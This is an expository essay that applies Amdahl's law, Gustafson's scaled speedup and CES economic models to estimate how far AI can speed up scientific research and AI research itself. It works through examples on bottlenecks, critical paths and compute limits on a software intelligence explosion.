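# Why speeding up parts of research may not speed up discovery: Amdahl's law applied to science and AI research

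## How the slow steps limit the whole

Under Amdahl's law, when some steps of a process become faster and others do not, the unchanged steps limit how much faster the whole process can go. Gene Amdahl, a designer of IBM mainframes, used this argument in 1967 to question the value of parallel computers. It applies equally to constructing a building or running a research project.

AI systems can now search a literature, write code, analyse data and draft a paper in a small fraction of the time a person needs. They do much less to shorten an animal experiment, a round of peer review or a clinical trial. Opinions differ widely on how much AI will speed up science overall. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, replies that grant decisions, patient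 recruitment, mouse breeding and ethics approvals set the pace of biomedical research, and that AI currently improves almost none of them. There is a similar dispute about AI research, where faster research would produce better AI, which could speed up research again.

### Amdahl's argument and the formula

In the 1960s some engineers proposed to build faster computers by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967) objected that much of a computer's work could not be divided among processors. In ordinary production runs, 40% of the instructions were for what he called data management housekeeping, and that share had barely changed in ten years. The housekeeping appeared to be sequential, meaning that each operation had to wait for the one before. A specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Amdahl therefore put the limit at five to seven times the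 speed of a sequential machine, however many processors worked on the rest. The lower figure follows from halving the housekeeping. If 20 of every 100 units of time remain sequential, the job still takes 20 units even if the other 80 are eliminated. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much.

Amdahl's paper contains no equations. According to a tribute in HPCwire (2015), the formula appeared on his slides at the conference, where he argued that a machine with 64 processors, the ILLIAC IV, would run only two to four times faster. Willis Ware called the formula "Amdahl's law" in a RAND report three years later, and the name remained in use, though Amdahl never used it. In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), he described the formula as an upper limit for one kind of machine, in which a single instruction unit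 drives many arithmetic units.

The derivation takes two lines. Suppose a process lasts a time T. Steps that fill a share p of that time become s times faster, and the remaining share, 1 − p, stays as it was. The new duration is

T_new = (1 − p)T + pT/s

The overall speedup S is the old duration divided by the new one, and T cancels:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the overall speedup S approaches a ceiling of 1 / (1 − p). The ceiling is 2 when the accelerated share is half of the original time, and 10 when it is nine tenths. If steps speed up by different factors, each step's share of the original time is divided by its own factor, and S is 1 divided by the sum of the results.

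### One project, worked through

A hypothetical research project lasts 100 weeks, with its steps done one after another. AI makes three of the steps (reading, coding and analysis, and writing) ten times faster. The table gives the weeks for each step and includes two variations. In one, the same three steps become instant. In the other, they become ten times faster and something else halves the time for experiments.

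| Step | Without AI | Three steps 10 times faster | Three steps instant | Three steps 10 times faster, experiments halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coding and analysis | 30 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Writing | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Experiments | 35 | 35 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Review and coordination | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | 100 | 55 | 50 | 37.5 |
| **Overall speedup** | 1 | 1.82 | 2 | 2.67 |

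Speeding up half of the work tenfold makes the whole project less than twice as fast. Better AI for reading, coding and writing can then save at most five more weeks, whereas halving the time spent on experiments would save 17.5. Experiments took 35% of the time in the original project and take 64% in the faster one.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculation to a hypothetical 36-month biomedical project. The project has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, 3 of which are biological waiting time that cannot be shortened. Doubling the speed of everything else cuts the project to 19.5 months. In the paper's most extreme case, cognitive work becomes 100 times faster and the rest of the physical work 25 times faster, which cuts the project to 3.6 months,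 a tenfold speedup. The three months of waiting then make up 83% of the project, up from 8%. If only cognitive work becomes 100 times faster, the project still takes a little over a year.

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 31 PhD students who do research on computer systems. Algorithm design took 21.5% of their time and evaluation 20.1%. The paper's AI method automates these two stages, often within hours, but researchers still choose the problem, build the test framework and write the paper. With those shares, the formula limits the overall speedup to 1 / (1 − 0.416), or about 1.71 times. However, the students reported how they divide their effort, and the formula needs each stage's share of elapsed time.

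### Choosing the right share

The accelerated share p is a share of elapsed time, and counting kinds of task instead can badly inflate it. Hebenstreit and colleagues divide biomedical research into nine tasks, of which only the execution of experiments is physical. They asked eight senior researchers about their own past projects, which had lasted 72 months on average, and the researchers estimated that cognitive tasks took 73% of the time. An AI that did those tasks instantly would make the research at most 3.7 times as fast. Using the share of tasks as p (eight of nine, or 89%) would put that ceiling at 9 times.

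Working hours are also a poor guide to elapsed time. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and another in which reviewers spent only about six hours on a review in each round. A tool that did the reviewer's reading in minutes would save the author less than a day per round, unless the manuscript also spent less time waiting for the reviewer to get to it. Even the 73% may therefore overstate what AI can speed up, because it counts the whole publication process as cognitive work.

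A related mistake is to treat the speedup on some tasks as the speedup of the whole job. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff using a coding agent in January 2026. The agent cut the time for the tasks they gave it by factors of about 1.5 to 13. The analyst regarded these factors as a soft upper bound on the staff's productivity gain and thought the true gain was substantially lower.

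Steps that overlap need separate treatment, which Kelley and Walker (1959) developed for engineering projects in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*. Their method starts from a diagram of which jobs must precede which. A job is critical if any delay to it delays the project, and a chain of critical jobs from start to finish is a critical path. It is the longest chain in the diagram, and its length is the duration of the project. Other jobs, which Kelley and Walker called floaters, have time to spare, so finishing them early does not shorten the project.

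Suppose the researcher in the 100-week example writes the paper while the experiments are running. Writing is then off the critical path, so the project takes 90 weeks. Making reading, coding and writing ten times faster cuts it to 54 weeks, a speedup of 1.67. The earlier figure of 1.82 is too high for this schedule because it includes nine weeks saved on writing, which no longer shorten the project.

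People are not especially good at guessing which jobs are critical. Kelley and Walker tested their method on the construction of a chemical plant, a project of 393 jobs, of which only about 10% were critical. Of 156 deliveries and design constraints, seven were critical, and the company's regular schedulers had missed three of them. The critical path also changes as a project gets shorter, because jobs that once had slack lose it.

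Research steps repeat and many research projects fail, complications that a chemical plant mostly lacks. Suppose the 30 weeks of coding and analysis and the 35 weeks of experiments are split into five rounds, each with six weeks of coding and analysis and seven weeks of experiments. With AI, each round takes 7.6 weeks. If better analysis also makes one round unnecessary, the project takes 47.4 weeks. That is a speedup of 2.11, which exceeds the ceiling of 2 because the ceiling was calculated for five rounds. Faster analysis could just as easily lead a group to add a sixth round.

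Failed projects have a similar effect. If a group abandons two projects after their experiments for every one it completes, each success takes 250 weeks of work without AI: 100 for the completed project and 75 for each abandoned one, which never reaches writing and review. With the three steps ten times faster, the total is 133 weeks, a speedup of 1.88. Avoiding one of the two failures would reduce the total to 94 weeks and raise the speedup to 2.66, about the same speedup as halving the length of every experiment gave in the single project. Choosing projects well takes little time, so it has little effect on p, but it determines how often a group goes through the slow steps.

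### Latency, throughput and backlogs

Everything so far concerns latency, the time one project takes. Throughput is the number of projects finished per year. A laboratory that runs four 100-week projects at once completes about two a year. If it doubles its staff and equipment, it can complete about four a year, but each will still take 100 weeks.

Claims about faster science often confuse running more experiments at once with finishing each one sooner. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples in parallel and carried out 688 experiments in eight days, roughly 40 times the manual rate. They point out that such systems gain mainly from working in parallel and around the clock, and much less from doing any single task faster. The distinction hardly matters for screening hundreds of unrelated compounds, but it matters a great deal when each experiment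 depends on the result of the last.

The limit on throughput is also stricter than Amdahl's law. In a chain of steps, the step with the least capacity sets the rate of the whole, and speeding up any other step adds nothing. Suppose a group produces ten testable ideas a month and its laboratory can test ten. If AI raises the number of ideas to 50 and the laboratory still tests ten, the queue grows by 40 a month. After a year, 480 ideas are waiting, and a new one that joins the end of the queue will wait four years to be tested.

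A sensible group would rank the ideas in such a queue and test only the best fifth. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) assigns this task in the short term to human experts, who would use their knowledge of laboratory work to prune AI systems' proposals and reorder the requests. The extra ideas then lead to more discoveries from the same ten tests a month only if the ranking is better than chance. A reader's comment under Blekhman's essay proposes checking this by testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the favourites and comparing how often each set succeeds.

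### Gustafson's reply

Gustafson (1988) reported in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The programs simulated stress in beams, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, and their sequential parts took 0.4 to 0.8% of the time. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for shares of that size, but Gustafson's team obtained 1,016 to 1,021.

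The formula was not at fault. Amdahl had assumed a problem of fixed size, and Gustafson observed that hardly anyone uses a bigger computer that way. Scientists given more processors choose a finer grid or more time steps, and let the program run for about as long as before. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine while the loading of the program and other sequential parts stay roughly constant. The natural comparison is then between the time the large problem takes on the fast machine and the time it would have taken on the slow one. If p′ is the accelerated share of the time on the *fast* machine, the result is

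Scaled speedup = (1 − p′) + p′s

This has no ceiling. It rises in a straight line with s.

In the 100-week project, the researcher could keep spending 50 weeks on reading, coding and writing and do ten times as much of each. Without AI, that larger project would have taken 50 + 500 = 550 weeks, so the scaled speedup is 5.5, against 1.82 for the original project. Both figures are correct, but they measure the speedup for different amounts of work. The larger project has ten times as much analysis but the same number of experiments. The extra analysis may be worth a lot if existing data hold undiscovered results, but it is worth little if the experiments were limiting discovery.

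In a May 2026 note, METR (2026) made the same comparison for a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and code, with AI doubling the speed of the coding. The same work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. If the engineer keeps splitting the day evenly, they produce what would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. For someone who divides their time sensibly, the gain in *value* lies between the two. The gap widens as the speedup grows, because people take on work that they wouldn't have bothered with when it took longer, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". Epoch AI, a research group, studied contributors to OpenAI's Codex software and estimated that on 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's output would have taken an engineer without AI more than 24 hours. Epoch AI treats such estimates as an upper bound on time saved,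 since without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

The estimated gain from a speedup depends on when somebody measures the accelerated share of work. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, works through a fivefold speedup on tasks that fill 10% of a person's time. If the tasks filled 10% before the person had AI, and the mix of work stays fixed, output rises by 8.7%. If they fill 10% afterwards, it rises by 40%. A survey that asks current AI users how they divide their week, and puts the answers into Amdahl's formula, will get the wrong number.

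### What the law takes for granted

Amdahl's formula is correct as algebra, but applying it to research can give wrong answers because it assumes that a project does the same work, in the same arrangement, before and after the speedup. The project with one fewer round and the project with ten times the analysis don't meet this assumption because their amount of work changed.

Labs can also rearrange the steps. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced a laboratory able to go from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Its method included getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. The approvals still take time, but no individual drug candidate has to wait for them.

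The formula also assumes that researchers cannot replace a slow step with a fast one, such as by simulating a compound instead of synthesising it. Cunningham shows that, for people who divide their time so as to produce the most, Amdahl's formula gives the smallest possible gain, which applies when no task can stand in for another. The gain is largest when the fast tasks can replace all the others, and it then equals the full speedup of the fast tasks. In the 100-week example, the overall speedup can therefore range from 1.82 to 10.

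The speedup is smaller if AI creates work of its own. If checking the AI's reading, code and drafts takes five weeks, the project lasts 60 weeks instead of 55 and the speedup falls to 1.67. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a reason to expect this extra work in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80%, a person has to check the work every 22 steps, so a task twice as long needs twice as many checks. People have less checking to do where a machine can do it, as with software tests or formal proofs in mathematics. Liang expects the burden to persist in work such as strategy and design, where only people can judge whether the output is good.

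## Economic models of research as linked tasks

In the 100-week project, the overall speedup was 1.82 if no task could stand in for another and 10 if the fast tasks could replace all the rest. Economists call inputs complements when plenty of one cannot make up for too little of the other, and substitutes when it can. Most inputs fall between these extremes, and a single number can describe where. The economist Benjamin Jones uses such a number in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) to calculate how much machines can speed up research on a fixed budget.

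### Jones's model

Jones treats research as a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. People can do any of them, and machines can do a share γ. "Machines" here means AI but also microscopes, centrifuges and statistical software. If r(j) is the amount of task j that gets done, then

Rate of progress ∝ [∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

This is a CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") function, a kind of average. It is the arithmetic mean when θ = 1, the geometric mean when θ = 0 and the harmonic mean when θ = −1, and it approaches the smallest value as θ falls towards minus infinity. The lower θ is, the more the weakest task limits overall output. Suppose two equally important tasks both start at 1, and the output of one then grows without limit. The geometric mean also grows without limit, the harmonic mean never exceeds 2, and the minimum stays at 1.

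Machines also have a cost advantage over people, C, defined as output per dollar spent on machines divided by output per dollar spent on people, averaged over the tasks that machines do. C is at least 1, because otherwise the laboratory would use people.

The laboratory has a budget D, which it divides among the tasks so as to make the fastest progress. People produce H units of a task for a wage w, and machines produce M units on average for a price μ. Jones's solution, his equation 8, amounts to

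Rate of progress ∝ D / [γ(μ/M)^a + (1 − γ)(w/H)^a]^(1/a), where a = |θ| / (1 + |θ|)

The denominator is an average cost of getting tasks done. If people did everything, γ would be zero and the denominator would be w/H. Dividing the rate of progress with machines by the rate without them cancels the budget. Since C = Mw/(Hμ), the speedup over all-human research is

S = [(1 − γ) + γC^(−a)]^(−1/a)

Economists often give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), instead of θ. In those terms a is simply 1 − σ.

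### Amdahl's law as a special case

When tasks cannot replace each other at all, θ is minus infinity and a equals 1. The formula becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − γ) + γ/C)

This is Amdahl's law with γ in place of the accelerated share p and C in place of the step speedup s, except that γ is a share of cost rather than time. When humans do all the research, every task in the model takes an equal share of the budget, so the share of tasks equals the share of cost.

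Jones associates Amdahl's law with θ = −1, because a computer's overall speed is the weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. This is correct if resources stay with the task they started on. In equation 8, the laboratory can move money between tasks, so Amdahl's law corresponds to a = 1.

The table gives the speedup when machines can do 60% of tasks, for three values of θ.

| Cost advantage of machines (C) | No replacement (a = 1) | θ = −1 (a = 1/2) | θ = −1/2 (a = 1/3) |
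|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.17 | 2.88 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 4.73 | 6.74 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 6.25 | 15.6 |

The ceiling rises from 2.5 in the first column to 6.25 in the second. Suppose machines make 60% of the tasks free and the laboratory at first keeps its people on the same tasks. If tasks cannot replace each other, progress does not speed up, because the slow tasks are as slow as before. At θ = −1, abundant analysis partly makes up for scarce experiments, and the harmonic mean rises to 1/0.4 = 2.5. The laboratory then moves the freed 60% of its budget to the other 40% of tasks. Those tasks receive 2.5 times as much money, which multiplies progress by 2.5 in both cases. The total gain is 2.5 without replacement and 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 with partial replacement.

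The San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), the transcript of a talk, gives a simpler calculation. Jones supposes that half of all research tasks become infinitely productive and takes the harmonic average of one and infinity, which is two. He concludes that "bottlenecks kill infinities". The example keeps spending on each half of the tasks unchanged. If the laboratory moved the money it saved on the first half to the second, the gain would be fourfold.

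Getting close to the higher ceilings also takes a larger cost advantage. With a cost advantage of 100, research without replacement has almost reached its ceiling, while research at θ = −1 is still well short of 6.25. At θ = −1, when a task becomes 100 times cheaper, it is best to increase the amount of it tenfold relative to the tasks that people still do. If the machine tasks are analysis and the others are experiments, the laboratory does about 22 times as much analysis and 2.2 times as many experiments as before, which the formula converts to 4.73 times the progress. Without replacement, the laboratory does 2.46 times as much of both.

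The dispute is therefore over how much a laboratory gains from 22 times as much analysis when it can run only 2.2 times as many experiments. The general argument for replacing scarce work with abundant work is that researchers rarely need the two in fixed proportions. A chemist can simulate thousands of compounds and synthesise only the most promising, and a biologist can reanalyse old data before collecting more. The argument weakens as the amount of extra work grows, because the thousandth simulation is probably less useful than the tenth. It fails when only the scarce work can answer the question, such as whether a compound is toxic in a living animal.

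### What better machines are worth

Research already uses machines, so Jones bases his own results on present-day spending. In American and OECD statistics, labour accounts for about two thirds of spending on research and development, and everything else for about a third. A small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of spending. If machines became 10% more productive at everything they now do, progress would be about 3.3% faster. Further improvements add less, because machines' share of spending falls as they get better.

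Jones works through several larger changes with θ = −1. The last column of the table shows the results of his formulas for the same starting shares if no task can replace another.

| Change | Gain at θ = −1 | Gain with no replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| AI does half of those tasks and becomes infinitely productive at them | 1.44 | 1.2 |
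| Machines take over every task but get no better | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of people's tasks | 4 | 2 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of people's tasks | 225 | 15 |

The second row accounts for the large part of non-labour spending that goes on buildings, materials and instruments, which better AI would not replace. The third row may look low for complete automation because Jones assumes that machines already do half of all tasks, for a third of the money. At θ = −1, this implies that machines cost a quarter as much as people for the same work. Research is then already 1.78 times as fast as all-human research, and using the same machines for every task would make it four times as fast. If machines cost as much as people, automating the remaining tasks would gain nothing on a fixed budget.

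Jones concludes that the share of tasks machines can do matters more than how good they are at a few of them. For a tenfold acceleration at θ = −1, machines must take over about half of the tasks that people now do. At exactly half, even infinitely productive machines would speed up research only ninefold. To reach tenfold, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as today's if they took over 60% of people's tasks, but only about ten times as productive if they took over 80%. Jones applies this to Amodei's predicted "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would not speed up research tenfold if more than half of people's tasks had to happen outside a computer.

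The order of importance is the same in both columns, but the amounts differ greatly. With 90% of people's tasks automated, the limit is 225 or 15, depending on a parameter that nobody has measured for AI. It is therefore unclear from the model whether near-complete automation would make research somewhat faster or transform it.

These are gains in one field of research at the moment the machines improve, and they may fade if the easier discoveries come first, which Jones calls "fishing out". Gains in one field also have to combine with progress elsewhere before they raise living standards, and the slow fields again count for more than the fast ones. Jones calls this "double bottlenecks". Longer lives, for example, require progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and much else, because the failure of any vital organ is enough to kill. In the San Francisco Fed talk, he extends the point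 to the wider economy, where computing per dollar has improved by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades while average productivity has roughly tripled. People now spend far more on restaurant meals, which have hardly changed, than on computers.

A modest acceleration in growth would still matter a great deal. Jones calculates that if annual growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times.

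### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Jones usually sets θ to −1, based on a study of scientific teams. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) compared the citation impact of papers and patents with the past impact of the people who produced them. The scores of low-impact members predicted a team's result better than those of high-impact members, and the result was typically near the harmonic average of the members' scores. According to Jones, θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields studied, with a median of about −1.

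This is good evidence that a brilliant colleague cannot fully make up for a weak one, but much weaker evidence about AI. The study looked at differences in the people on a team, whereas the model depends on what happens when one *task* becomes abundant. Two co-authors may both analyse data and both run experiments, so we cannot tell from their citation records whether more analysis could replace an experiment. Researchers also tend to team up with others of similar impact, and the model extrapolates from these fairly even teams to machines that are a hundred times, or infinitely, more productive than people.

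Jones's second argument comes from the history of research tools. A large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Telescopes and microscopes improved human sight enormously without removing the other obstacles to discovery. If research worked like a geometric mean, improvements of this size should have caused an explosion of progress. This history is therefore evidence against θ near zero, but it cannot be used to distinguish θ = −1 from no replacement at all, because even an infinitely good tool has a limited effect in either case. Jones also admits that the rate of progress in economics is hard to measure.

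He proposes estimating the parameters field by field, using AI benchmarks. One of his examples is PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. In the 2025 results he cites, the best AI system could do 21% of them. A figure like this could serve as γ for replication, though it would need frequent updating and would be little help in estimating how well AI can choose what to study. To estimate θ, experimenters would have to vary how much of each task gets done and observe the effect on the final result.

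An average benchmark score can also mislead when tasks are strong complements. In the talk, Jones points out that 98% is an excellent exam score, but the missing 2% can ruin a research project, just as one failed part can destroy a rocket.

### Better ideas and fewer failures

In Jones's model, having a good idea is one task among many. But a good idea can also reduce the number of times a group has to go through the slow tasks, as when the group in the earlier example avoided one of its two failed projects. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, build this effect into their model. They divide discovery into four stages and multiply them:

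Scientific productivity = question generation × idea generation × design generation × testing

Productivity here means the growth rate of knowledge per scientist. The question term is the probability that a team comes up with a question in a given period. The idea term reflects how well the team searches combinations of existing knowledge. The design term is the probability that a proposed candidate passes its test, and the testing term is the number of tests a scientist can do per unit of time.

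Their running example is the search for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. Suppose that one candidate in 100 works, so a team needs 100 tests on average to find one. If an AI model raises the success rate to one in 20, the team needs an average of 20 tests. Productivity rises fivefold, although each test takes as long as before. Because the stages are multiplied together, a gain in any stage raises the total by the same proportion. In Jones's model, the total would rise by less because the other tasks would limit it.

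The gains in the equation are limited because a probability cannot exceed 1. A team that already has a question in 80% of periods can gain at most 25% by having one more often. A success rate of one in 20 can improve at most twentyfold, after which only faster testing will help. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the team always has enough scientists for the tests it needs. A better design tool therefore lets a smaller team make the same discoveries, but does not necessarily speed them up.

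Their survey of individual fields gives the slow stages more weight than the equation does. In materials science, the AI system GNoME evaluated more than two million possible crystals and identified 380,000 as stable, but making and characterising samples is still expensive. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that screens materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics questioned how well the proposed materials bind the gas, and one of the model's developers replied that the team had not set out to identify new materials conclusively. In the equation, a prediction that fails in the laboratory lowers the success rate for designs, so a long list of candidates is not by itself a gain.

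Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that human judgment will remain indispensable at several stages for about ten years, but some of their own evidence weakens this assumption. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that they treat as a test of abductive reasoning (guessing the rule behind a few examples), AI scores rose from the low single digits in 2025 to 54% by January 2026, against a human baseline of 60%. They have not estimated any of the four terms for a real field, and they recommend studies that follow research groups before and after they adopt AI.

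### Is 90% of science routine?

Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* gives a much more definite limit. It models a task as many small decisions, a fraction of which are novel, meaning that an AI agent cannot predict what the person wants. People have to make the novel decisions themselves, so that fraction corresponds to 1 − p in Amdahl's law. If roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is generating insights one after another, the maximum speedup is tenfold. Liang notes that this would fit Amodei's prediction of a century of biological progress in five to ten years.

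Liang assumes the 90% figure, introducing it with an "if" and citing no study of how scientists divide their work. The paper's simulations do not estimate it either, because they take novelty fractions of 10%, 30% and 80% as inputs. Liang also discusses studies of software developers, but none of them measures how much scientific work is routine.

The match with Amodei's prediction is weak support, because a wide range of routine shares would fit it. Compressing 50 years into ten is a fivefold speedup, which requires a routine share of at least 80%. Compressing 100 years into five is a twentyfold speedup, which requires at least 95%. Liang's own numbers do not quite produce the prediction. With a routine share of 90%, a century of research would shrink to ten years only if routine work took no time. With the tenfold speedup of routine work that Liang describes as plausible, research would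 be 5.3 times as fast, and the century would take 19 years.

In a study by Hebenstreit and colleagues, eight researchers estimated that cognitive tasks took 73% of their projects' time. This is the closest measured figure to Liang's 90%, but it cannot replace it because the study separated thinking from physical work, while Liang separates routine work, such as running assays, from novel work, such as having new ideas.

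Liang's argument that insights must come in sequence is more persuasive than the number. If each breakthrough depends on understanding the last one, adding agents will not help. But this argument applies only to working in parallel, and Liang accepts that an AI system thinking 100 times faster than a person could fit a year of these insights into a few days. The limit therefore holds only as long as people supply the insights. Liang also expects the novel share to shrink as AI systems learn from experience. If it fell from 10% to 5%, the ceiling on the speedup would double.

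### Moving money to the slow steps

Much of the gain in Jones's model comes from moving money to the tasks machines cannot do. In the example with γ = 0.6, a laboratory has to pay for 2.5 times as much human work on those tasks. Jones assumes it can do so at existing wages, because research is only about 3% of the economy. That seems reasonable for research as a whole, but less so for a single speciality, where every laboratory might want the same few experimentalists at once.

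Some evidence suggests that laboratories move resources this way. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Cavalli (2024), which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, arrived. The laboratories needed them to validate and interpret the predictions. But Agrawal and colleagues expect the opposite in materials science, where AI may draw researchers into design and leave the physical synthesis of materials short of staff.

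Jones's formula leaves out the extra work of coordinating a larger team. In Liang's model, everyone on a team has to coordinate with everyone else, and there is more to integrate when AI helps each person produce more. With Liang's illustrative values, AI cuts the basic work tenfold, but the shortest possible project time falls only from 100 units to 55. The best team size falls from 100 people to 18.

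Jones measures progress per dollar, and the model also leaves out waiting time that money cannot shorten, such as the three months taken by biological processes in Hebenstreit and colleagues' hypothetical project. The speedup of 6.25 is therefore best read as a gain in throughput, and the gain in latency could be much smaller.

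## Whether computing power limits AI research

In AI research, most experiments are training runs. To test a new learning algorithm, a researcher trains one model with it and one without, then compares the two. This takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models.

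Research labour could soon become much less scarce than compute. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a leading developer's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems.

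In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe how AI systems that do research could improve AI software, which would then let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. They call it a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating this way without new hardware. The main obstacle is that the easier improvements come first. They find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which in their model is enough for an explosion. But they name two other obstacles: fixed compute limits the number of experiments, and each new generation of AI may take months to train.

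### The ceiling when compute is fixed

Economists usually analyse the first obstacle with the CES function from Jones's model, reduced to two inputs. If L is research labour and K is experiment compute, then

Pace of progress = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on compute, and ρ does the same job as Jones's θ. If we set both inputs to 1 today, the pace today is also 1. Now let labour grow without limit while K stays at 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, so only the compute term is left:

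Ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 4 if ρ is −0.5 and 32 if ρ is −0.2. The table gives the pace for several amounts of labour.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
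| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

The row for ρ = −1 gives Amdahl's law, where α is the share of the work that does not speed up. Jones's laboratory could do better than Amdahl's law by moving money to its slow tasks, but a developer with a fixed stock of chips cannot.

The ceiling is also sensitive to α. If a company divides its budget efficiently, α equals compute's share of research spending at the starting point. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the other two thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would be 7.6 instead of 32.

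### Evidence from manufacturing

Epoch AI argued that limited compute would stop a software-driven acceleration early. It had no estimate of ρ for AI research, so it cited a 2014 study of American manufacturing, in which Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value and equal weights on labour and compute, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now. Even that pace would not last, because new ideas would become harder to find while compute stayed the same.

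Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100, and gives several reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to AI research.

One problem is extrapolation. The studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. In the formula with equal weights, doubling the labour makes progress 1.33 times as fast if ρ is −1 and 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0. These results are close, but if ρ is −1, adding labour can never more than double the speed of progress, while if ρ is 0 there is no limit. A small error in measuring the effect of a doubling could therefore make it impossible to tell which case applies.

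Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an input that has become abundant. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. The studies measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers might also become cleverer and think faster. Davidson expects compute to limit these improvements less.

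He gives more weight to the argument that the implied ceilings are too low to believe. Abundant AI labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software, and factories have few equivalents. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. However, this estimate rests largely on his intuition about the maximum speed, so it doesn't help someone with the opposite intuition.

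Davidson adds that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. By the formula, it matters sooner, because with 1,000 times today's labour, research would run at 10 times today's pace if the value is −0.2 and 32 times if it is 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

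### Small tests and frontier tests

A commenter on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* tested the formula against the history of AI. In the 13 years since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, compute for AI experiments had grown roughly 100-million-fold, and the labour devoted to frontier AI research had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two inputs matter equally today and ρ is −0.4, then compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%. The commenter found this hard to believe, and it is difficult to reconcile with how much researchers' ideas contributed to the field.

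The objection is weaker if research is limited by the number of *near-frontier experiments*, meaning tests not much smaller than the largest training runs. As those runs have grown, each such test has come to need far more compute, so the number that developers can run has changed much less than the amount of compute they have.

The choice between the two versions also determines whether better algorithms can relieve the shortage. The CES formula gives the pace of research at one moment. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that this does not settle whether progress accelerates, because accumulated ideas can make the same chips more productive. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the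 value of ρ.

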